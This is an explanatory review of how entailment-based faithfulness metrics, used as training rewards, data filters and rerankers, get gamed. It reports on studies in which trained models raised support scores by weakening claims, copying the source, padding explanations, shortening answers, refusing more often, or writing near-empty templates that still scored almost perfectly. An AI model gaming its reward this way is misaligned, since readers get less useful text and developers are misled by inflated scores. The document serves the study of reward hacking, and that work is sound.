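# Gaming entailment-based faithfulness metrics used as training rewards and filters

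## Entailment checkers and the three ways they steer text generation

An entailment-based faithfulness metric is an automatic score for how well a source supports a machine-written text. It relies on a checker, a model that takes the source and one sentence of the text and returns the probability that the source supports the sentence. Researchers built these metrics to evaluate summaries, but developers now also use them to choose among a model's drafts, filter its training data, or provide the reward in reinforcement learning (training that makes a model more likely to produce outputs that score well). With any of these uses, a model can score higher without its text being better supported by the source, which researchers call gaming the metric.

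In grounded generation, a language model writes from a text supplied with the request, such as a document to summarise or passages that a search system retrieved for a question. The source has to support every claim in the output. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate problem from accuracy about the world at large, where a model answers from memory. Models often fail to meet the requirement. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) cited studies in which up to 30% of machine-written summaries contained something inconsistent with their source. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reported that when four open models of up to 9 billion parameters answered five sets of questions, the passages still failed to support between 2% and 40% of the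 sentences that the models had put in their own words.

### Entailment

A text (the premise) entails a statement (the hypothesis) when it gives sufficient grounds to accept the statement. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, use a short news story that makes a good test case. A magnitude-4.8 earthquake struck north of the Italian city of Lucca, people as far away as Milan and Florence felt it, and there were no immediate reports of injuries or damage. Take three sentences about that story:

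- "People in Milan felt the earthquake." The story supports this.
- "The earthquake struck south of Lucca." The story contradicts this.
- "The earthquake struck just before dawn." The story gives no time of day, so it neither supports nor contradicts this.

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labeling a premise and hypothesis pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Contradiction and neutral can be hard to tell apart. Huang and colleagues label as neutral a summary that reports seven deaths and more than 100 injuries, although a stricter reader might say that the source's phrase "no immediate reports of injuries" contradicts it. Many checkers drop the distinction. The widely used checker introduced in *MiniCheck* (2024) sorts claims only into supported and unsupported, on the grounds that contradictions were rare in the paper's test data. Other checkers keep the distinction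 because it matters in their field. For medical answers, *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) gives an entailed claim a weight of +1, a neutral claim 0 and a contradicted claim −1.5.

A text entailed by its source is faithful to it, but may still be false if the source is wrong. Suppose the officials had misread their instruments and the Lucca earthquake was really a 5.1. A summary that gives the reported 4.8 would be faithful but false, and correcting the figure to 5.1 would make the summary unfaithful. Jacovi and colleagues require a response to keep to the document even where outside knowledge conflicts with it.

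### From a source and an output to a score

The calculation starts by splitting the output into units. Pham and colleagues use sentences, while Ji and colleagues use atomic claims, which are short statements with one fact each. The choice can change the result, as an example from *MiniCheck* shows. A generated sentence reports that some airlines call weather and labour problems uncontrollable, and that experts disagree. It contains four claims: the airlines' view of weather, their view of labour, and the experts' disagreement on each. In the source interview, the expert disputes only the part about labour. The output therefore scores zero as one sentence but three out of four as separate claims.

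Checking finer units also takes more computation. *MiniCheck* reports that a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 atomic facts, so checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 queries. The paper's checker reached high accuracy on whole sentences without splitting them into facts.

Next, the checker scores each unit against the source. Early NLI models did this badly. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to their having been trained on single-sentence premises and then applied to whole documents. It splits the document into sentences, scores every pair of source sentence and summary sentence, and combines the results. Later checkers use longer passages. AlignScore, as *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes it, splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens (word pieces) and keeps the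 highest score that any chunk gives a sentence. *MiniCheck* similarly accepts a sentence if any one document supports it. This assumes that a single document holds all the evidence for the sentence and that the sentence makes sense by itself, which it may not if it begins with "She".

Last comes aggregation. Pham and colleagues write the common form as

$$R(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,g(y_s, P) \ge \kappa\,\right]$$

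where *y* is an output of *n* sentences, *P* is the set of source passages, *g* is the checker's probability that *P* supports sentence *y_s*, and κ is a threshold, usually 0.5. The bracket counts 1 when the sentence passes and 0 when it fails. The support score *R* is therefore the share of sentences that pass. If the checker returns 0.97, 0.81, 0.52 and 0.10 for a four-sentence answer, three pass and the score is 0.75. AlignScore would average the probabilities and report 0.60. Jacovi and colleagues are harsher and fail a whole response for a single ungrounded claim.

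The formula does not include the user's question, so it does not measure relevance. The Lucca story also mentions that almost 300 people died in an earthquake in L'Aquila in 2009, and a "summary" containing only that fact would score 1. The formula does not measure completeness either, because *n* counts the sentences in the output, not the facts in the source. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) makes this point with motor-racing briefings checked against telemetry. The support score is a form of precision, the share of the output's claims that are correct, and the paper pairs it with recall, the share of the recorded facts that the output includes.

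The formula also doesn't measure informativeness. In one of Jacovi and colleagues' examples, a request for the reasons a company's revenue fell gets the reply that the company faced challenges, which the annual report fully supports. The formula also doesn't distinguish sentences the model composed from those it copied from the source. These gaps do little harm when the score only describes text written for other reasons, but they become a problem when the score is used to decide what gets written.

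### Kinds of checker

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, sort the metrics into four families. One of them, which generates questions about a summary and compares the answers that the summary and the source give, plays no part in the recent reward designs described below. The other three do:

- NLI models are classifiers trained on general or medical collections of premise and hypothesis pairs.
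- Purpose-trained checkers learn from data closer to the job. AlignScore trains on seven language tasks, and *MiniCheck* on synthetic documents in which the support for a fact is spread over two sentences. With 770 million parameters, *MiniCheck*'s best model matched GPT-4 on its benchmark at a four-hundredth of the cost.
- Prompted language models are general-purpose models with an instruction to judge support. The wording matters a great deal. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its agreement with human labels ran from 49.5 to 70.2 on a 100-point scale (macro-F1, which weighs the supported and unsupported classes equally).

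All three kinds of checker now serve as rewards. In 2023 the typical choice was an off-the-shelf NLI model, and NLI is still used in medicine. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) rewards a medical question-answering agent with an entailment score, and Ji and colleagues compare a medical NLI classifier with three checkers built on language models. They also list VERITAS, a 2025 system that adds a faithfulness reward to the training of a search agent. Outside medicine, purpose-trained checkers are common. Pham and colleagues use Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger model related to those in *MiniCheck*, and *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) applies the detector HHEM-2.1 to each sentence of a model's reasoning. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) uses the third kind, with the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B as judge.

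### Three uses

**Choosing among candidates.** The generator writes several outputs for one request, the checker scores them all, and the system returns the best. Kryściński and colleagues describe an early case from 2019, in which Falke and colleagues used NLI models to rerank candidate summaries. The checker runs on every unit of every candidate, so eight candidates of five sentences each take 40 checks per source passage, and these checks are repeated for each new request. Because the generator never changes, selection can only favour texts it would have produced anyway, which limits how far the chosen text can drift.

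**Filtering training data.** Before training starts, the checker discards examples whose output the source does not support, usually in one pass. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, filtered XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and kept 60% of the training set. *MedAgent-R1* instead filters the output of a stronger teacher model, keeping only cases with a correct answer and a high enough average entailment score. The generator adapts to the checker indirectly, by learning from the examples that remain, but the checker does not score the generator's own writing. Preference training is similar, except that the checker ranks pairs of answers in advance and the model learns to favour the higher-scoring one.

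**Rewarding a policy.** In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes an output, the checker scores it, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The updated policy then repeats the cycle. Roit and colleagues used the log-probability of entailment as the reward, together with a KL penalty, a term that penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting model. Much recent work uses GRPO, which samples a group of answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Pham and colleagues sample eight answers per prompt.

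A checker used as a training reward has to grade outputs at every update. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) reports about 300,000 grading calls over a 200-step run, or about 1,500 per update. Each update also feeds the checker's mistakes back into the policy. If the checker overrates a certain phrasing, a fixed generator benefits occasionally by chance, but a policy in training produces that phrasing more often with each update. Agents that run their own searches also face what *MedAgent-R1* calls a dual-control problem, because the policy influences the evidence as well as the answer. It can retrieve too little, or so much that something is bound to support the claim.

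### Gaming, and how to measure copying

Gaming means raising the support score without making the model's own claims better supported or the output more useful. When training causes this, it is usually called reward hacking. Neither term implies intent, because gaming can arise whenever an optimiser reinforces whatever scores well. Ramprasad and Wallace use "gaming" more narrowly, for text that exploits a checker's reliance on surface cues to get a wrong verdict. The wider sense also covers cases where every verdict is right. For example, in early runs for *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), a reward for grounding alone made one model's answers much shorter within a few training steps, and a short answer may well be fully supported.

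The support score cannot expose gaming, since a rising score is what gaming looks like. Researchers turn instead to held-out checkers, which played no part in training or selection, and to measurements of the text itself. For copying, the standard pair comes from Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, a study of how news summaries borrow from their articles. Their procedure moves through the summary from left to right. At each word it looks for the longest run of words, starting there, that also occurs in the article. It marks that run as a fragment and carries on after it. With *S* for the summary, |*S*| for its length in words and *F* for the set of fragments *f*,

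$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in F}|f| \qquad\qquad \text{Density} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in F}|f|^2$$

Coverage is the share of the summary's words that lie in a copied fragment. Density is the sum of the squared fragment lengths divided by the number of words in the summary, so longer fragments count for more. A ten-word summary with one fragment of three words and another of four has a coverage of 7/10 = 0.7 and a density of (9 + 16)/10 = 2.5. If the seven copied words were each a separate fragment, coverage would still be 0.7, but density would fall to 0.7. If the whole summary were a single copied fragment, coverage would be 1 and density would be 10.

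Coverage alone is a weak sign of copying, because a fragment can be a single word and any summary shares names and common words with its source. On XSum, Roit and colleagues' ordinary supervised summariser had a coverage of 69% but a density of only 0.79, which suggests it reused words from the source but few phrases. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, a supervised model trained on Reddit posts had a coverage of 95% and a density of 5.5, so it was clearly copying whole phrases.

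For individual sentences, Pham and colleagues use a related but stricter measure called the copy share, which is the fraction of words inside verbatim matches of at least five words. The ten-word summary with fragments of three and four words has a copy share of zero. Pham and colleagues count a sentence as copied if its copy share is at least one half, and otherwise as authored, meaning that the model wrote it itself. The test compares strings, so a close paraphrase with a few words swapped still counts as authored.

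## Why a support score can rise while the text gets worse

A support score can rise while the text gets worse for two reasons. The first is omission, where the score leaves out qualities that readers want, such as relevance and detail, even though the checker judges every claim correctly. The second is checker error, where the checker accepts some claims that the source does not support, and selection or training favours the outputs that contain them. A perfect checker would eliminate checker error but not omission, because the score would still be calculated from its verdicts in the same way.

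Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes experimentally in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models on medical and science questions, each with a rubric listing the criteria for a good answer, and a language model judged which criteria each answer met. A stronger judge wrongly credited about a seventh as many criteria as a weak one. But even training with the stronger judge produced answers that other judges, which did not see the rubrics, rated below the untrained model's. The answers were more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less factually correct, concise and relevant.

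### Omission

Suppose that a source entails a claim *p*, and that *p* entails a second claim *q*. Then the source entails *q* too. Replacing a supported claim with a weaker one that follows from it therefore never loses support. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, give a chain of this kind:

- Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969.
- Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission.
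- Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot.
- Michael Collins was a pilot.

A source that supports the top line supports all four, and a support score pays the same for each.

The argument also works with probabilities. If *p* entails *q*, then *q* is at least as probable as *p* given any source. A checker that returned exact probabilities would therefore never score the weaker claim lower, and a claim that falls short of the threshold can often be weakened until it passes. "The earthquake struck just before dawn" fails against the Lucca story, but it entails "The earthquake struck", which passes and is no use to anyone who already knows what the story is about. Real checkers will break this rule on some pairs of claims, but better checkers will follow it more closely.

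An answer with ten claims, seven of which the source supports, scores 0.70. The table shows six ways to change this answer, scored by a checker that is never wrong.

| Change | Supported claims | Score | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one safe claim and delete the rest | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | No unsupported claims, but six supported facts are gone |
| Weaken the three unsupported claims to generalities | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | The seven facts and three nearly empty sentences |
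| Replace the three with sentences copied from the source | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | The seven facts and three accurate quotations, which may not bear on the question |
| Add ten trivially true claims | 17 of 20 | 0.85 | All three unsupported claims, in a text twice as long |
| Delete exactly the three unsupported claims | 7 of 7 | 1.00 | The seven facts and nothing else, which is a real improvement |
| Correct the three unsupported claims from the source | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | Ten facts |

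Five of the six changes earn a perfect score, though their effects on the reader range from a large loss to a large gain. Correcting a claim is harder than cutting or weakening it, because it requires finding the right fact in the source rather than just sensing which claims are risky. Optimizing only for the score therefore doesn't favor correction over the easier changes.

Weakening and copying have some value here, since the original answer would have misled the reader three times. The three generalities are worse than deletion only because they take a little time to read. The larger danger is that the model can also weaken the seven good claims, or drop six of them, without lowering its score.

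Padding, by contrast, raises the score without removing the unsupported claims. If three of ten claims are unsupported, adding *m* trivial supported claims makes the score 1 − 3/(10 + *m*). Adding fifty brings it to 0.95, but no number brings it to 1. A text containing only trivial supported claims does score 1. Jiang and colleagues point out that a biography repeating "Biden is a human." ten times would get a perfect score for factual precision, which uses the same formula but checks claims against a knowledge base.

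Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, state the general problem exactly. Call the score used in training the proxy reward and what the developer really wants the true reward, and let *J* be the amount of each that a policy earns on average. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

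It is easy to find two policies where the one with the higher support score writes the worse text. Suppose π writes nine useful supported claims and one unsupported one, for a score of 0.9, while π′ writes only "The earthquake struck", for a score of 1. Most readers would prefer the text from π.

A reward can leave something out without becoming hackable. In Skalse and colleagues' example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom never ranks a worse result above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic does, because it scores a clean attic (one point of true reward) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (two points). So the danger depends on how much value the proxy leaves out, and a support score leaves out relevance, completeness and informativeness.

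Skalse and colleagues also prove that almost no proxy is safe by this standard. If policies may mix behaviours at random in any proportion, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The standard is strict because a proxy fails if any change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, even if training would never find that change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical definition, in which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the policy it started from.

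Pham and colleagues found a case that fits this looser definition using an entailment reward. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on the support score alone and tested it on ASQA, a set of factual questions that need long answers. The score rose from 87.1 to 98.9, while the share of expected short answers that appeared in the text fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. A held-out checker also accepted more of the sentences that the model had written itself (96.1%, compared with 82.5%), so errors peculiar to the training checker do not explain the rise. The effect was more extreme with Llama-3.1-8B, which ended up producing a template of nearly empty sentences. Both checkers gave this text 99.8, although it contained only 0.5% of the expected answers. Detecting such omissions requires a measure of what the score leaves out, in addition to a held-out checker that can expose checker error.

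### Checker error

Selection makes a checker's mistakes matter more than its average error rate suggests. Suppose a checker wrongly passes one unsupported claim in twenty, and each of eight candidate answers contains one unsupported claim among otherwise sound ones. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one candidate gets a perfect score by mistake is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Whenever that happens, the system returns a candidate the checker was wrong about. With 60 candidates, the chance rises to 95%, even though the checker's error rate is unchanged.

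The same thing happens with graded scores. If each score is the true quality plus some random error, the highest of *n* scores probably belongs to a good candidate that also had a favourable error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the size of this effect. When true quality *X* and error *Z* are independent and normally distributed, with *Z* averaging zero, a candidate whose score is *s* above average has an expected true quality above average of

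$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and scoring error vary equally, half of any apparent advantage is luck, on average. The best-scoring of eight candidates then appears to be about 2.0 standard deviations of quality better than average but is really about 1.0 better. With 100 candidates the figures are about 3.5 and 1.8, so the shortfall and the true quality both grow. Independent random error makes selection less effective, but it doesn't make the chosen text worse, on average, than a random pick.

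True quality falls only if high scores are associated with something that makes the text worse. Gao and colleagues suggest that this happens when optimization produces texts unlike those the scoring model was trained on. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the model keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps. The equivalent for an entailment checker would be a feature such as word overlap with the source, which usually accompanies support but can occur without it.

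Mahmoud and colleagues measured how a model learns to exploit such mistakes during training. On medical answers from the untrained model, their weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria, according to the majority view of three stronger models. Of the criteria that the judge newly credited during training, the three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% at the first checkpoint and 65% by the end. The rise from 39% to 65% is a like-for-like comparison, but the 10.3% figure has a different base. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the unanimous rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. The two judges also made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, most often passing an answer that met only part of a criterion. A held-out checker can therefore share the blind spots of the checker used in training.

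A checker can also agree well with human labels and still be poor at selecting the best answer. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) points out that selection depends on telling apart the candidates for one request. In its example, the best of four candidates has a quality of 0.90, but the judge gives all four the top score, so the choice is random and the expected quality is about 0.74. Support scores are prone to such ties because a short answer's score can take only a few values and many candidates may reach 1.

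### Over-optimization curves

To compare amounts of optimization, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It averages log(*P*/*Q*) over the outputs of the new distribution *P*, where *Q* is the old one, and is zero when the two are identical. For choosing the best of *n* candidates, known as best-of-*n* sampling, it has a simple form:

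$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula follows from ranking outputs by score. Let *u* be the share of the model's outputs that score below a given one. Best-of-*n* makes that output *n·u*ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before, and the divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen outputs. It is 1.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for the best of 8, 3.6 for the best of 100, and only 10 for the best of 60,000. The derivation assumes that no two candidates tie. Support scores can tie, so for them the formula gives an upper limit. If every candidate scores 1, for example, best-of-*n* changes nothing and the divergence is zero.

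Gao and colleagues used this measure to see how true reward changes as optimization continues. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model, a model that scores answers by how much people would prefer them, stand in for the truth. They used its verdicts to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimized against those. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the true reward:

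$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α sets the early gain and β the later loss, and both have different values for the two methods. The best-of-*n* curve rises to a peak at *d* = α/2β and falls back to its starting level at *d* = α/β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, or about 150 candidates, and eight candidates are enough for 80% of the maximum gain. The smaller model's own score keeps rising past the peak, so it can't be used to decide when to stop.

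The best-of-*n* curve was chosen using data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they did less damage at the same distance. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same effect, so KL divergence is not a fair way to compare the two methods.

Later work extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-*n* experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth and up to 8,192 candidates. They asked how the highest achievable gain depends on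 *M*, the number of comparisons used to train the smaller model, and on *K*, the allowed KL divergence. Their answer is roughly

$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

Once *K* passes about log *M*, further optimization yields no reliable gains, and extra training data raises this limit only slowly. In the experiments, which used from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, this square-root form explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 99.0% for plain log *M* and 57.1% for a straight line in *M*.

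These curves mostly measure the equivalent of checker error. Gao and colleagues treat the large model's judgments as correct by definition. They describe the gap between such judgments and what people want as a separate source of over-optimization, which their experiment does not capture.

### The limits of a KL penalty

The usual defence in reinforcement learning is a KL penalty of β times the divergence, where β is the penalty's strength, not the constant in the curves above. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It did not raise the true reward the policy reached at a given divergence, although they thought this might depend on their training settings.

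*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty gives no protection when the proxy reward is true utility plus a heavy-tailed error. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. A policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily little divergence from the starting model and no improvement in true utility.

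The proof raises the probability of a very rare, very high-scoring output by a small amount. Suppose a policy gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to outputs that score 10,000, which adds 10 to its average reward. If the starting model produced such outputs once in a trillion times, as a heavy tail might allow, the change increases the KL divergence from that model by only about 0.02 nats. If the tail were exponential, with a starting probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, the increase would be about 10 nats. When errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite result: weakening the KL penalty lets true utility grow without limit, provided that utility has no upper bound.

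An ordinary support score never exceeds 1, so it cannot meet the heavy-tail condition, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe. The log-probability of entailment that Roit and colleagues used has no lower limit, but it never exceeds 0, so it cannot produce enormous rewards either. The condition may be uncommon even for preference rewards. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random text. They attribute the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues saw to error that is not independent of utility.

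For entailment rewards, a simpler argument about KL penalties matters more. Pham and colleagues point out that the best policy under a penalty of strength β is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where π_ref is the starting model. At their setting of β = 0.04, an answer that scores 1.0 gains a factor of e^7.5, or about 1,800, over an answer that scores 0.7. Raising β to 0.43 would cut the factor to 2. But the factor depends only on the score, and in the ten-claim example a careful deletion and a retreat to one safe claim both score 1.0. A stronger penalty holds them back equally. (GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the factors in a real run will differ.)

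Their experiment is consistent with this. When trained with the penalty, Qwen3.5-9B copied no more than it had before training, but its answers shortened from 74 to 60 words and its refusal rate rose from 6.1% to 14.7%. The penalty favours answers that the starting model was already likely to write, so it can change which shortcut a policy takes.

### Evidence beyond entailment rewards

Pham and colleagues tested omission and the KL penalty on an entailment reward. They also found that, before any training, choosing the highest-scoring of eight answers increased copying for every model and question set they tried. The over-optimization curves, the square-root law and the heavy-tail theorem come from work on preference rewards or from mathematics. There is good reason to expect a gap between checker score and true support to develop in the same way, but the fitted curves may not apply to a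 score that has a ceiling and many ties.

Experiments with other rewards help show which flaws a model will exploit in training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can compute the true reward exactly. An access policy allows or blocks a request based on ten features, and a model has to cite the features that explain the decision. When the training reward checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, the training reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true reward instead raised it to 0.871 on average.

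The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were enough to determine the decision. The logic is the same as with weakened claims, because a sufficient set of features stays sufficient when more are added. Random errors in the reward slowed learning but didn't teach the model to exploit the reward. The direction of the padding result was the same in all ten repeat runs, but the size of the damage varied too much to predict.

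*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) addresses a disagreement over whether reinforcement learning amplifies the mistakes of automatic graders or merely tolerates them. It found more hacking when the model could exploit the same mistake across many prompts, and the effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. Two repairs that removed the same number of grading mistakes led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart. A checker's overall error rate may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it works as a reward. Weakening, copying and cutting claims work on almost any source, so a policy can learn these shortcuts on one prompt and reuse them on others.

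## Reranking candidate outputs by entailment score

Reranking, which means choosing the highest-scoring of several candidates, helps only if at least one candidate is better than the generator's usual output and the checker can identify it. When researchers first tried reranking news summaries with NLI models, in 2019, better candidates were often available, but most of the models were poor at identifying them.

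### The 2019 experiment

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, worked with summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. Their summariser used beam search, which builds many versions of a text in parallel and keeps the most probable ones, so it finishes with a ready-made list of candidates. They scored a candidate *S* of *n* sentences against a document *D* as

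$$\sigma(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{d \in D} N(d, s_j)$$

where *N*(*d*, *s_j*) is the NLI model's probability that source sentence *d* entails summary sentence *s_j*. The formula takes the highest probability over the source sentences because one of them is enough to support a claim. It averages over the summary sentences because all of them need support.

Averaging lets high-scoring sentences offset a low-scoring one. A summary with sentence scores of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.20 averages 0.73 and ranks above one with three scores of 0.70, even though the first probably contains an unsupported sentence. The study's human labels followed a stricter rule, under which one incorrect sentence made the whole summary incorrect.

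For the validation test, Falke and colleagues drew five candidate summaries for each of 200 documents, and crowd workers labelled all 1,000 as correct or incorrect. For 107 documents, the five included at least one correct and one incorrect summary, so the choice among them determined whether the selected summary was correct. The table gives the results for these 107.

| Ranked by | Incorrect summaries in first place | Documents improved | Documents made worse |
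|---|---|---|---|
| Original beam order | 42.1% | – | – |
| BERT | 28.0% | 25 | 10 |
| InferSent | 38.3% | 24 | 20 |
| ESIM | 39.3% | 23 | 20 |
| SSE | 45.8% | 18 | 22 |
| Random choice | 50.7% | 16 | 26 |
| Decomposable attention | 51.4% | 13 | 23 |

Two of the five NLI models did worse than the original order, and one of them did no better than chance. BERT clearly helped, though two-thirds of the errors remained. It made 25 changes for the better and 10 for the worse, and a split at least that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time if each change were equally likely to help or hurt.

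The best-known test used ESIM because the BERT model was not ready in time for the human evaluation. ESIM selected one of 100 beam candidates for each of 100 new articles, and the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. It replaced 11 incorrect summaries with correct ones and 14 correct summaries with incorrect ones. Coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about 69% of the time, so the result gives no sign that ESIM helped but does not establish that it did harm. Nor is the result evidence against BERT. ESIM's advantage on the validation set had been only three documents.

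The increase from five candidates to 100 may have contributed, since a larger pool gives a checker more chances to overrate a bad text. But Falke and colleagues did not test reranking with only five candidates on the test articles, so the effect of pool size can't be separated from that of other differences. The 100 candidates for a test article also may not have included a correct one.

In one example, a news sentence reports that a home built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser and his wife has opened for inspection the day after his death. A candidate summary incorrectly said "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing." All five models gave this summary an entailment probability of at least 96%. Only BERT gave a higher score to the correct alternative, which said that the home was built for Fraser and his wife. InferSent gave the correct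 sentence 34%.

Falke and colleagues suggest two causes: NLI models rely on word overlap, and their training data differed from news text. The false sentence consists entirely of source words in their original order, with the middle cut out. The correct sentence does too, so word overlap cannot distinguish them. The copy-share test would count the false sentence as copied, because more than half of its words come from one verbatim run.

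### Stronger models on the same sentences

Falke and colleagues also released 373 pairs of summary sentences, each containing a correct and an incorrect version of the same content. Their best model, ESIM, ranked the incorrect sentence higher in 32.4% of pairs, while crowd workers chose it in 16.1%. The pairs became a small benchmark, and newer models soon closed most of the gap with the crowd workers.

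Barrantes and Herudek (2020), in *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models*, added training examples that people had written to fool earlier NLI models. This raised the accuracy of RoBERTa, a larger successor to BERT, from 78.6% to 82.6%. Their BERT model scored 71.3% even before the extra training, compared with the 64.1% that Falke and colleagues had reported. They could only guess that the implementations differed, which would account for some of the apparent progress since 2019.

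*Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020) checked each grammatical link in a sentence, such as the link between a verb and its subject, and averaged the results. This method scored 83.6%, one pair short of the human score of 83.9%. An ordinary NLI model built on ELECTRA scored 82.0%. A simple rule that counted the grammatical links shared with the source scored 74.8%, better than the BERT-based NLI model.

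These results are encouraging, but choosing between two sentences is easier than finding the best of 100 summaries. The ELECTRA model's accuracy on the sentence pairs also swung widely during training while its accuracy on ordinary NLI steadily improved, so a better NLI score did not reliably mean a better reranker. The retrained model still made the old kind of mistake. In one of Barrantes and Herudek's examples, a man called Saleh describes a masked militant who appears in beheading videos, but the model gave a much higher score to the incorrect sentence, in which Saleh himself appears in them. Neither study reranked whole summaries, so neither measured the effect on copying or on human ratings of the chosen text.

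### How far gains carry over to other metrics

If reranking by one metric makes summaries more faithful, scores on other faithfulness metrics should improve too. Chaudhury, Swaminathan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *X-FACTOR* with seven metrics. They sampled summaries from the model PEGASUS at several temperatures (settings for how random its word choices are) and used each metric to choose among them. The table shows the changes on XSum for four of the metrics. ANLI is an NLI model trained on the adversarial examples, FactCC is a classifier trained on artificially corrupted summaries, and FactGraph adds a graph of the text's meaning.

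| Chosen by | ANLI | SummaC | FactCC | FactGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | **+10.9** | +0.5 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| SummaC | +1.7 | **+1.2** | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| FactCC | +0.1 | +0.1 | **+12.5** | +0.7 |
| FactGraph | −0.4 | +0.5 | +4.3 | **+5.9** |

Choosing outputs by ANLI or FactCC score raised that metric by more than ten points but hardly changed the others. Choosing by SummaC produced modest gains on all the metrics. The scales differ, so these gains can't be compared point for point, but the figures in bold for ANLI and FactCC are still a very misleading measure of the improvement in faithfulness.

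The gains carried over better to other metrics on CNN and Daily Mail articles. Choosing candidates by FactCC score raised FactCC by 22.6 points, SummaC by 4.2 and FactGraph by 2.5. Single-word overlap with human-written summaries fell from 38.8 to 36.6.

Chaudhury and colleagues did not ask people to rate the reranked summaries, and their showcase example suggests why that matters. In the article, United Nations officials warn that genocide and ethnic cleansing could engulf South Sudan. In the summary chosen using FactCC, the civil war "has been described as" both. The paper presents this as supported by the article, but the summary turns a warning about the future into a description of the present.

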